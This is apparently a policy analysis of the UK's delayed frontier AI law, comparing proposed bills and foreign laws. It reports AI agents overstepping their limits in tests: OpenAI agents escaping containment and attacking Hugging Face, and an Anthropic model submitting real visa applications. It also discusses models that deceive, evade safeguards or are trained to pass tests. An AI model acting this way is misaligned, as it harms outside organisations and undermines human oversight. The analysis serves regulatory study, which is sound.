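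Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has a lighter proposal. Holmes (2026) summarises his private member's bill, which would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor risks to the whole system. The bill would also put six principles into law: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, contestability and inclusion. The first five are close to the principles that ministers published in 2023 without giving them legal force.

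Holmes designed the bill mainly for present harms. Holmes (2025) applied its clauses to cases such as harmful content on social media, and Computer Weekly's *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI* reports that he chose eight examples of people already living with the effects of unregulated AI. His bill would require businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to open their systems to accredited auditors. This could apply to both OpenAI and a shop with a customer service chatbot. The bill gives the Authority no specific power to obtain an unreleased frontier model or block its launch.

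### Rules for a handful of developers

Chi Onwurah has suggested the simplest frontier rule, which would bar developers that skip AISI's tests from selling in Britain. It would need no new regulator, and Parliament would not have to define a safe model, because developers would only have to let AISI test their models. The rule would need a time limit for AISI, so that a shortage of staff did not keep a product off the market. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability in four days, although full testing would take longer. The rule would also need a second part covering bad results, since a developer could otherwise receive an alarming report and launch the model anyway.

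OpenAI called in September 2026 for binding rules limited to the few frontier developers. This is closer to Labour's manifesto than to the position of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wants duties for companies throughout the supply chain. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* presents the company and British lawmakers as agreeing that AI needs a real legal framework, but OpenAI and the committee disagree about which companies it should cover. OpenAI's support is more than an attempt to burden smaller rivals, because the rules would apply to OpenAI itself. However, it could support regulation in principle and still oppose most of the ten measures that the BIST Committee wants.

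The campaign group ControlAI has gone much further and written a full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It would ban any AI system that could seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. An individual who built one could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to order the model destroyed.

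The draft would cover today's frontier AI through its rules on "precursors", which include four skills that an AI system can use without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. If a developer's work materially improved one of these skills, a court would presume that it had created a substantial risk of superintelligence. A company in Britain could therefore face prosecution if it trained a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra without properly considering the risk.

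ControlAI would also make it a crime to let AI carry out a large part of AI research unless people approved each important stage. AISI's directors say companies already use AI to build their next models, so this rule could affect what they do now.

The draft's enforcement powers are more useful as a model for other bills. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a system without letting the developer watch, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the tests. Ministers could suspend work that broke the rules. They could also issue a renewable emergency direction lasting up to six months, even if the company had broken no rule. Other parts of the draft need more work. For example, the penalty clause for ignoring safety precautions refers to the wrong subsection.

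The draft's largest weakness is that work done wholly outside the United Kingdom would not be an offence, so the law would miss most of the training that American and Chinese companies do. It would mainly affect research in Britain, including at Google DeepMind in London, and a company could avoid it by moving that research abroad. ControlAI would address this by requiring ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

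More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government does not support the ban.

### The four fullest proposals compared

| | BIST Committee | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Holmes | ControlAI |
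|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Mainly frontier developers | Everyone in the AI supply chain | Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI | Anyone developing dangerous AI in Britain, and suppliers of computing power |
| What triggers the duties | Internal use, release and serious incidents | Risk to human rights | Developing, deploying or using AI | Dangerous skills, or AI doing AI research |
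| Testing | Legal access, independent checks and evidence before release | Approval before supply or use of high-risk systems | Accredited auditors | Inspectors test systems, unobserved if they choose |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory | Regulator monitors harms | No specific duty on frontier developers | Scheme that protects careful companies that report their own accidents |
| Power to stop | Regulator could restrict or halt deployment | Regulator could take systems off the market | No specific power over frontier releases | Suspension notices and emergency directions |
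| Liability | Clearer liability and redress | Duties shared by role, with sanctions | Mostly left to regulators and existing law | Criminal penalties, up to life in prison |
| Frontier risk alone? | No, though its parts could go into separate laws | No | No | Yes |

### Objections to the contents

Scientists have not agreed on how to measure some of the risks a frontier law would regulate. Rough writes that there is still disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The Tony Blair Institute called safety standards and the science behind them "nascent", and raised the possibility of giving ministers interim powers until a later bill.

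This objection is much stronger against some of the ten measures than others. Parliament can require developers to hand over models, report accidents and leave whistleblowers alone without deciding what test score counts as safe. Access and reporting would also produce some of the evidence needed to improve standards. A power to block a launch is harder to justify while the science is unsettled. The developer would want to know which result would fail its model, and could go to court if other experts disputed the test. A first bill could therefore start with access, reporting and whistleblower protection, and reserve the power to block for clear and severe dangers until standards improve.

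Another objection is that large companies will shape the rules. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned of this danger, known as regulatory capture, as each developer seeks a framework that favours it. Companies know the most about frontier models and can afford to attend every consultation. They could persuade a regulator to adopt tests they already pass, or safety procedures that a new competitor cannot afford. If the regulator had a legal right to see a company's models and internal test results, it would depend less on what companies choose to tell it.

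The definition of a frontier model is an obvious target for regulatory capture. Before its October hearing, the BIST Committee asked whether companies should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent tests (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026)). A company that can classify its own model as less capable can avoid the whole law. The regulator should at least be able to overrule the company's classification.

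Few British start-ups could afford to train a frontier model, so a law confined to frontier developers would place almost no direct duties on them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' proposal would regulate a small firm selling a high-risk recruitment tool, though it would treat low-risk products lightly. A frontier law might still hurt start-ups indirectly, because many build on other companies' models, including cheap open-weight ones, and would lose customers if those models arrived late or not at all. Strict rules on irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights, would therefore be more expensive for small firms than rules on access to closed models.

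Lord Harper worries that Parliament works too slowly. He told peers in June 2026 that he supported a short law based on principles, which existing regulators would apply. But he did not want a repeat of the Online Safety Act, with Parliament "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time", as Parallel Parliament records. To keep the law current, the human rights committee would put broad principles in the Act and leave the details to codes of practice. ControlAI would make ministers review the reasoning behind their precautions at least every six months. Both methods would keep rules up to date but also give ministers and regulators more power to change a company's duties without a full debate in Parliament.

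Some critics question whether a frontier law would target the right risks. According to IT Pro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*, the Lords committee behind the 2024 report thought ministers were exaggerating threats to human existence and neglecting more immediate dangers such as cyber attacks. The two kinds of risk have since become harder to separate because hacking is now among the fastest-improving abilities of frontier models. A law written for cyber attacks would therefore need many of the same powers as one written for loss of control.

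### The Hugging Face incident under three sets of rules

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, describe a series of test accidents over the summer that included the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and also affected government websites in Australia and the United States. They cite a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which experiments had gone wrong. They argue that the companies' test procedures were dangerously inadequate, and that the harm happened before any outsider had access to the models, so safeguards for customers would have come too late.

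| | Present law | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | BIST Committee's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer report? | Nothing specific to AI | Possibly a near miss or attack, if the bill covers the developer | Serious incidents, including those during tests |
| Who may investigate? | Police or the data protection regulator, within their own powers | Ministers or a regulator, if the bill covers the developer | A regulator with a right of access |
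| Who can order a halt? | No AI regulator | Perhaps ministers, on national security grounds | The regulator, if its power extends to internal tests |

Existing law mostly places reporting duties on the victim. An organisation must normally tell the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours about a personal data breach that puts people at risk. If intruders reached data about British users, Hugging Face would have that duty, even though OpenAI would know much more about why its agents had escaped.

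The police could investigate under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 if the case had a sufficient connection with Britain. But prosecutors would have to prove that a person intended to gain unauthorised access, and an engineer who designed a careless test probably did not. AISI or a Commons committee could ask the company for an explanation, but the company could refuse to give one.

The cyber bill would help only if it applied to OpenAI and the regulations covered accidents in a developer's own laboratory. The BIST Committee plans to assess the bill's protections against the evidence it has heard on safety testing and incident reporting.

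Under the committee's proposals, OpenAI would have to meet enforceable standards for containing its agents and report the escape. A regulator could then ask for records of the test and check whether the company had fixed the fault. It is less certain that the regulator could stop a test, because the committee describes the power to stop as applying to deployment. A bill would have to give the regulator explicit power to suspend an experiment as well as a product launch. The regulator could make cooperation a condition of selling in Britain, though it could not send inspectors to a laboratory in California.

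The other proposals would give mixed results. Onwurah's sales ban would not apply until the developer tried to sell the model. The human rights committee's duties begin at the design stage, so they could cover the test if the law treated the system as high-risk. ControlAI's proposal would let ministers issue an emergency direction, but the test could lead to prosecution only if a substantial part of the work was done in Britain.

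Any reporting rule also needs a sensible threshold. If companies had to report tens of thousands of failed experiments, officials might overlook the few that mattered. The BIST Committee's questions to developers suggest a better definition, under which an incident is serious if a model behaves deceptively, gets round its safeguards or copies itself without authorisation, or if there is evidence that human control may be failing. A model's attack on an outside organisation should count even if it does little damage. The same duty should apply to AISI's own tests.

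American developers may soon have similar duties at home. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and then asked an official to design the reporting process. If companies already have to write these reports for Washington, sending a version to London would add little work, though American officials might object to sharing sensitive details.

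An order to stop would probably have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because agents can do their damage before a regulator has heard of the test. Containment standards would have had a better chance of preventing the first attack, and reporting would be more useful against repeated accidents. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form but found the real one online. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August 2026. If Anthropic had noticed and reported the first of them in May, a regulator could have made the company fix the test before August.

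## What does the delay show about giving frontier AI a law of its own?

The delay gives some support to the view that a frontier law is easy to postpone because the harms it addresses have no identifiable victims. It gives more support to the view that tying the law to an unsettled dispute slows it down, and little to the view that laws on particular harms have reduced demand for it. But Labour's bill was already late when it covered only frontier models, so a narrow scope did not prevent delay. California and New York have both enacted separate frontier laws without waiting for a disaster.

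### Three claims and what would count against them

Each claim can be made to fit almost any delay, so it has to predict something that the evidence could contradict.

1. A government can postpone a frontier law cheaply because nobody can point to the people it would have saved. If so, measures with known victims should move faster than frontier rules, and frontier rules should speed up when the danger becomes concrete.
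2. Joining frontier rules to other AI questions makes them arrive later than they would alone. If so, the British bill should have made better progress before June 2025, when Peter Kyle added copyright to it, than afterwards.
3. Laws on particular harms satisfy enough people to weaken the demand for a frontier law. If so, calls for one should fade after a harm law passes. Such laws might instead prepare the way, by giving ministers a working example and campaigners new allies, and then the calls should hold up or grow.

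### Deepfakes, copyright and cloning

Labour promised rules for frontier AI and a ban on creating sexual deepfakes in the same sentence. The ban took effect within 20 months, while the frontier bill has not had a first reading. This is the best comparison the British case offers, because the same party made both promises to the same voters and had the same majority to carry them out. The promises also differ in the way the claim about victims requires, since a woman who finds a fake nude of herself can tell a minister what happened to her, while nobody can say whom a future model will hurt.

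Voters also supported banning deepfakes more widely than preventing superintelligent AI. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI on 18 and 19 October 2023, 86% supported a ban on deepfakes and 60% thought public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023).

However, the deepfake ban was easier in almost every other way too. It created an offence that police and courts could enforce against individuals. Ministers did not have to define a frontier model or consider whether American companies would leave, and no one lobbies Parliament on behalf of people who make fake nude images.

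Copyright is a useful test case because its victims are vocal and easy to identify. Musicians and writers could name the works they believed AI companies had taken, and they persuaded the House of Lords to vote for them repeatedly in 2025. But the AI companies had a lot to lose and said so, and there is still no new law on AI training. Identifiable victims were not enough to get a measure past organised opposition.

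Parliament has also legislated quickly when there were no victims. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the law on embryos did not cover cloned ones. Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act within three weeks, although nobody had cloned a human being. The Act created one simple offence, and hardly any businesses in Britain stood to lose money from it. A law on frontier AI would be harder to write and would have richer opponents.

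The psychological evidence is also weaker than the claim suggests. People tend to give more to one named sufferer than to a statistic, but Lee and Feeley's review, *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), found that the average effect across experiments was small. The experiments were mostly about donations and other help for individuals, and a minister deciding which bill to introduce faces quite different pressures.

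Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* tested five political messages on AI policy by asking people to rate them from moment to moment on a scale from 0 to 100. It found that the most persuasive messages named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. YouGov collected the data for the wider study, which surveyed 2,911 UK adults in December 2025.

Supporters of a frontier AI law can already name a handful of companies to regulate and a remedy, compulsory testing, but they have lacked a tangible harm to point to. A hospital having to turn patients away after an AI agent broke into its systems would probably be enough, even if nobody died.

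### Worried voters with other priorities

The public was uneasy about AI long before the warnings of September 2026. In an online YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults the previous December, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Only 20% were not very concerned or not concerned at all.

Voters have also supported specific measures when pollsters described them. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% of respondents to another YouGov survey favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence, 74% supported making AISI a regulator, and 71% supported a licensing regime. ControlAI, a campaign group, commissioned the survey to test its own proposals. People can agree with a proposal in a poll without having thought about it before or thinking about it again.

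Other questions come closer to measuring what people care about. During the Bletchley summit in 2023, YouGov asked Britons what they thought of first when AI came up. 18% chose the risk to humanity's survival, while 50% chose effects on everyday life such as jobs and society, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*.

The national statistics office, ONS (2026), asked adults between 3 and 28 June 2026 about the important issues facing the country. The most common answers were the cost of living (88%), the NHS (78%) and the economy (70%). When asked how AI might affect them badly, 81% mentioned difficulty telling whether news or information was fake, 77% the use of personal data without consent, and 63% a greater risk of cybercrime.

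These answers help explain why ministers could postpone the bill with little trouble from voters. Most people would have welcomed it, but few were likely to change their vote over it. The answer on cybercrime helps supporters of a frontier law more, because it connects an everyday worry with one of the most dangerous abilities of frontier models.

Concern for children may also help build public support for AI legislation. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026), based on an Opinium survey conducted from 16 to 22 April, found the public more negative than positive about AI, though many people were unsure. Parents were much more likely to be worried than excited. Campaigners for the Online Safety Act could appeal directly to parents, whereas campaigners for a frontier AI law mostly talk about risks to everybody.

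### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI researching pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. He believed that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Breese quotes him, and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan.

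His letter had more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that it led three US senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation.

British pollsters and politicians reacted quickly as well. In its daily question for 10 September 2026, YouGov asked whether AI "ending all human life" was a realistic or unrealistic prospect. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after a week of warnings, reported growing concern. By 2 October, three in five Britons were telling YouGov they were not fans of the AI giants (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). These polls don't measure whether people wanted a frontier law more than other things, such as shorter hospital waits.

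Coxon's resignation directly affected what MPs investigated. On 16 September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that the BIST Committee had invited Coxon to give evidence. Six days later, Liam Byrne summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to a hearing. He cited the warnings of "industry leaders and whistleblowers in recent weeks" and asked whether testing before release should be compulsory (Koopman, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*).

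It is harder to credit Coxon with the push for a ban on superintelligence. Alex Sobel introduced his private member's bill on 8 September, and an MP has to arrange a slot for such a bill in advance. The letter asking Andy Burnham to support it followed three days later. Its signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan. The bill and the letter probably got more attention because of Coxon, but ControlAI had long been organising support for a ban.

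Ministers rejected Sobel's approach and later proposed the AI clause in the cyber security bill instead of a frontier bill. Burnham changed his tone. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that he had once said he needed persuading to have a cabinet minister dedicated to AI. On 30 November, however, he told MPs that the world was "at the tipping point" (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Khan commented that "principles are not laws".

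The same gap appears in a written answer from the Foreign Office. The Conservative MP David Reed asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and about proposals to let the American government temporarily halt dangerous development. Chris Elmore replied on 3 December, citing AISI's testing and international talks, including a discussion of AI safety among G7 foreign ministers in November, but he did not mention a British law.

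If the claim about victims is right, frontier rules should speed up when the danger becomes concrete. By the autumn, AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and government bodies in several countries, which made the danger more concrete than in 2024, but there was still no frontier bill. However, most of the known victims were organisations, and three months with no new King's Speech is a short time in which to judge a legislature.

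### Why the Grok scandal moved faster

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why some alarms produce laws and others don't. He argued that a window for legislation opens when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution ready, and politicians are willing to act, all at the same time. These windows often close quickly, so a solution that isn't ready when one opens may come too late.

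In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland described a focusing event, one that draws attention to a problem, as sudden, fairly rare and harmful, or at least revealing the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. Coxon's resignation was sudden and everybody heard about it at once, but it was a warning of harm rather than a harmful event. The Grok scandal of January 2026 fits the definition much better because real women and children appeared in the images.

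Ministers brought the deepfake offences into force about a month after the scandal broke. Parliament had already passed the offences, so a minister only had to sign the regulations. The speed is therefore weaker evidence for the claim about victims than it first appears.

After the scandal, the government also promised to bring every chatbot under the Online Safety Act. It had no rules ready for this and did not open a consultation on them until December. The victims and the public anger were the same for both promises, but the measure that ministers still had to design took far longer.

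Readiness therefore explains the speed of the response to Grok at least as well as the existence of victims does. A lack of readiness also explains why ministers could make so little use of the alarm of September 2026. They had never published a draft of the frontier bill or consulted on one, so a prime minister who wanted to legislate then would have had to start almost from nothing. If Kyle's department had published even a short draft in 2025, Burnham could have decided on it within weeks.

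### The bill before and after it grew

The delay grew from months to at least a year in June 2025, when copyright was added to the planned bill, as we would expect if a larger scope slows the bill. By November 2025, ministers would not commit to any date until the copyright talks were over. Adding copyright clearly held up the frontier rules during that period.

The record before June 2025 supports the claim less well. In the seven months after Kyle promised the narrow bill, ministers published no text. A separate law may be quicker to finish once work on it starts, but ministers had hardly started this one.

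In December 2025 Liz Kendall ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill", according to Parker's *Great public expectations*. If size had been the only obstacle, she could have gone back to the narrow version, but she did not, and the King's Speech of May 2026 did not include it either. Adding copyright to the bill explains much of the delay between June 2025 and the following spring, but other causes must explain the rest.

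Combining subjects doesn't always slow a measure down. The deepfake ban went into the data bill and the AI clause went into the cyber security bill, both of which were already moving. Copyright did slow the frontier bill, because the two sides of that dispute were far from agreement. The dispute also held up the data bill, including the deepfake ban.

The number of subjects in a bill matters less than whether one of them is seriously disputed. A minister could safely add whistleblower protection to a frontier bill if hardly anyone objected to it. Adding payment for training data would draw the country's record labels, publishers and AI companies into a dispute over the bill.

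### Do laws on particular harms take the pressure off?

Demand for a frontier law continued after Parliament passed laws on particular harms. Five weeks after the Crime and Policing Act became law, peers asked Baroness Lloyd why the government had dropped the frontier bill. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI law in September, and the BIST Committee listed its ten gaps in November. Demand might have grown faster without the harm laws, but there is no sign that it fell.

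Laws on specific AI harms could plausibly delay a frontier law, though no minister has publicly given this as a reason. The government has banned sexual deepfakes and is consulting on chatbots, so it can say that it is acting on AI, which may have eased the pressure on ministers. It opened the chatbot consultation two days after Jonathan Reynolds rejected a frontier law on television. Such measures also take up officials' time and Parliament's limited time, leaving less for a frontier bill.

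There is better evidence that these laws can make a frontier AI law easier to draft. ControlAI's draft bill on superintelligence uses much the same formula for company fines as the Online Safety Act. Ofcom has shown how a British regulator can demand evidence from foreign technology companies. A minister drafting frontier rules could copy those powers.

Campaigners against particular harms have also begun to ask for duties on developers. In a poll commissioned by the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to stop the spread of child sexual abuse material, four in five UK adults wanted rules to make AI systems safe by design and compulsory tests of AI products for harm before release (Figueiredo, 2026, *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*). Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, similarly calls for AI to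 be "safe before sale". Neither demand depends on believing that AI could kill everyone.

The overlap has limits, because a charity that wants to know whether an image generator will produce abuse material might be content with a law that doesn't require tests for hacking. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act gives ministers a way to satisfy that charity through chatbot rules alone. If they did, supporters of a frontier law could lose a valuable ally, and the claim that harm laws reduce the pressure for one would look stronger.

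### Frontier laws abroad

Other legislatures have tried both separate and combined laws:

| Law | Scope | Outcome | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Separate | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | A narrow scope does not guarantee success |
| California's SB 53 | Separate | Signed in September 2025, in force from January 2026 | A frontier law can pass without identifiable victims |
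| New York's RAISE Act | Separate | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | The same |
| EU AI Act | Combined | In force since August 2024, with some duties postponed | Combining subjects slows a law but need not kill it |
| Canada's Bill C-27 | Combined | Died in January 2025 | A combined bill can take its AI rules down with it |

California's frontier AI bills are the closest match to the one Britain promised. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest developers but imposes lighter duties. They must publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and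 not retaliate against whistleblowers. Since both bills were narrow in scope, the lighter duties probably do more to explain why he signed the second.

Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes in the same month as his veto. In late 2024, California was thus in the position Britain is in now, with laws against particular harms but no frontier law. A year later, it had a frontier law as well. California's experience therefore counts against the claim that politicians see no need for a frontier law once they have laws against particular harms.

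New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law before she signed it. Both states' laws weaken the claim that a frontier AI law can pass only after people have been harmed. But California is home to most of the leading American developers, and few of them could seriously threaten to leave the American market. Reynolds has to worry that the companies could more easily do without the UK.

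The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 was mainly about particular uses of AI, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023, shortly before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on these models, which threatened the whole law. Adding rules on frontier AI to a law on present harms caused trouble, much as adding copyright did in Britain. But the Act still passed, and developers of general-purpose models now have legal duties in the EU that they do not have in Britain.

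What happened next is some evidence against the claim about victims. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned, but the EU postponed the duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, where it is easy to imagine the people affected. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. In the same amendment, legislators acted quickly on one vivid harm by banning AI "nudification" apps from December 2026.

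In June 2022, Canada's government introduced Bill C-27, which combined AI rules with a rewrite of privacy law. Members of Parliament were still working through the bill when the session ended in January 2025, and all of it died, including the parts with little opposition. This supports the claim that combining subjects in one bill is risky, although the immediate cause was a change of prime minister, which could have killed a short bill too.

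### Several causes at once

Britain has had only one frontier bill, and each time its prospects changed, several other things changed too. Kyle enlarged the bill in June 2025, while ministers were courting American investment, and left the department three months later. When Coxon's warning reached Westminster in September 2026, Burnham had been prime minister for less than two months and had just abolished the department that would have written the bill. AISI was also losing its early access to American models that month, which made ministers especially careful with Washington.

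No comparison within Britain can fully separate these causes. The closest is between the two halves of the manifesto sentence, but the measures they promised differ in their victims, their opponents and how hard they are to draft. The foreign cases add variety but also new differences, such as where the developers are based.

The causes may also depend on one another, as each may have been too weak on its own to stop a manifesto promise. Reynolds's fear of losing access to models gave him a reason to refuse a law, and the lack of identifiable victims made it easy to refuse. If an AI attack had closed a British hospital the week before he refused, he could still have made the same argument, but he would have had to make it to the patients.

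Britain is also an unusual case to learn from because people study it for its delay. A researcher who looked only at postponed laws would find that most lacked some obvious advantage, such as victims to point to or a simple subject, but many laws that pass, including SB 53, lack the same advantages.

### Present harm or catastrophe

The choice between separate and combined laws reflects a dispute about which dangers to address first. During the Bletchley summit in 2023, YouGov noted that the Trades Union Congress was warning Rishi Sunak not to lose sight of "here and now" threats to people's jobs. Three months later, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted ministers to deal with more immediate risks and do more to help British companies.

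The committee still accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) records that the committee noted the lack of early warning signs and recommended compulsory safety tests for high-risk models. Peers who thought the government worried too much about extinction had therefore asked for something close to a frontier bill's central power.

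The opposite worry is that present harms now take too much attention away from catastrophic risks. Iqbal Mohamed called the Commons debate of December 2025 to discuss how AI might directly harm or kill people, including by escaping human control. Other MPs raised bad advice for people with eating disorders, the quality of sign language translation, and LinkedIn's treatment of posts by women, according to Parallel Parliament. Mohamed also spoke about jobs, scams and electricity use. Backbenchers had three minutes each. These are all reasonable subjects for Parliament, but a minister answering them all in one short speech can say very little about any of them.

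By October 2026, Breese was describing legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing harm that had already happened. Her examples of present harm included damage to mental health and a false AI-generated intelligence report that could have led to military escalation. The report is hard to place in either category because it was a present failure that might have become a catastrophe.

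The two camps compete for parliamentary time and ministers' attention, so work on chatbots can take time from work on model testing. The Lords committee could also fairly complain that talk of extinction makes ordinary failures seem minor. But for a frontier bill, the powers each camp wants matter more than how many people share its concerns. Testers checking whether a model can hack and testers checking whether it can produce abuse images both need the developer to hand it over before release. Parliament could give them a right to that access without first deciding which danger is worse, although it would still have to decide who does the testing and what happens when a model fails.
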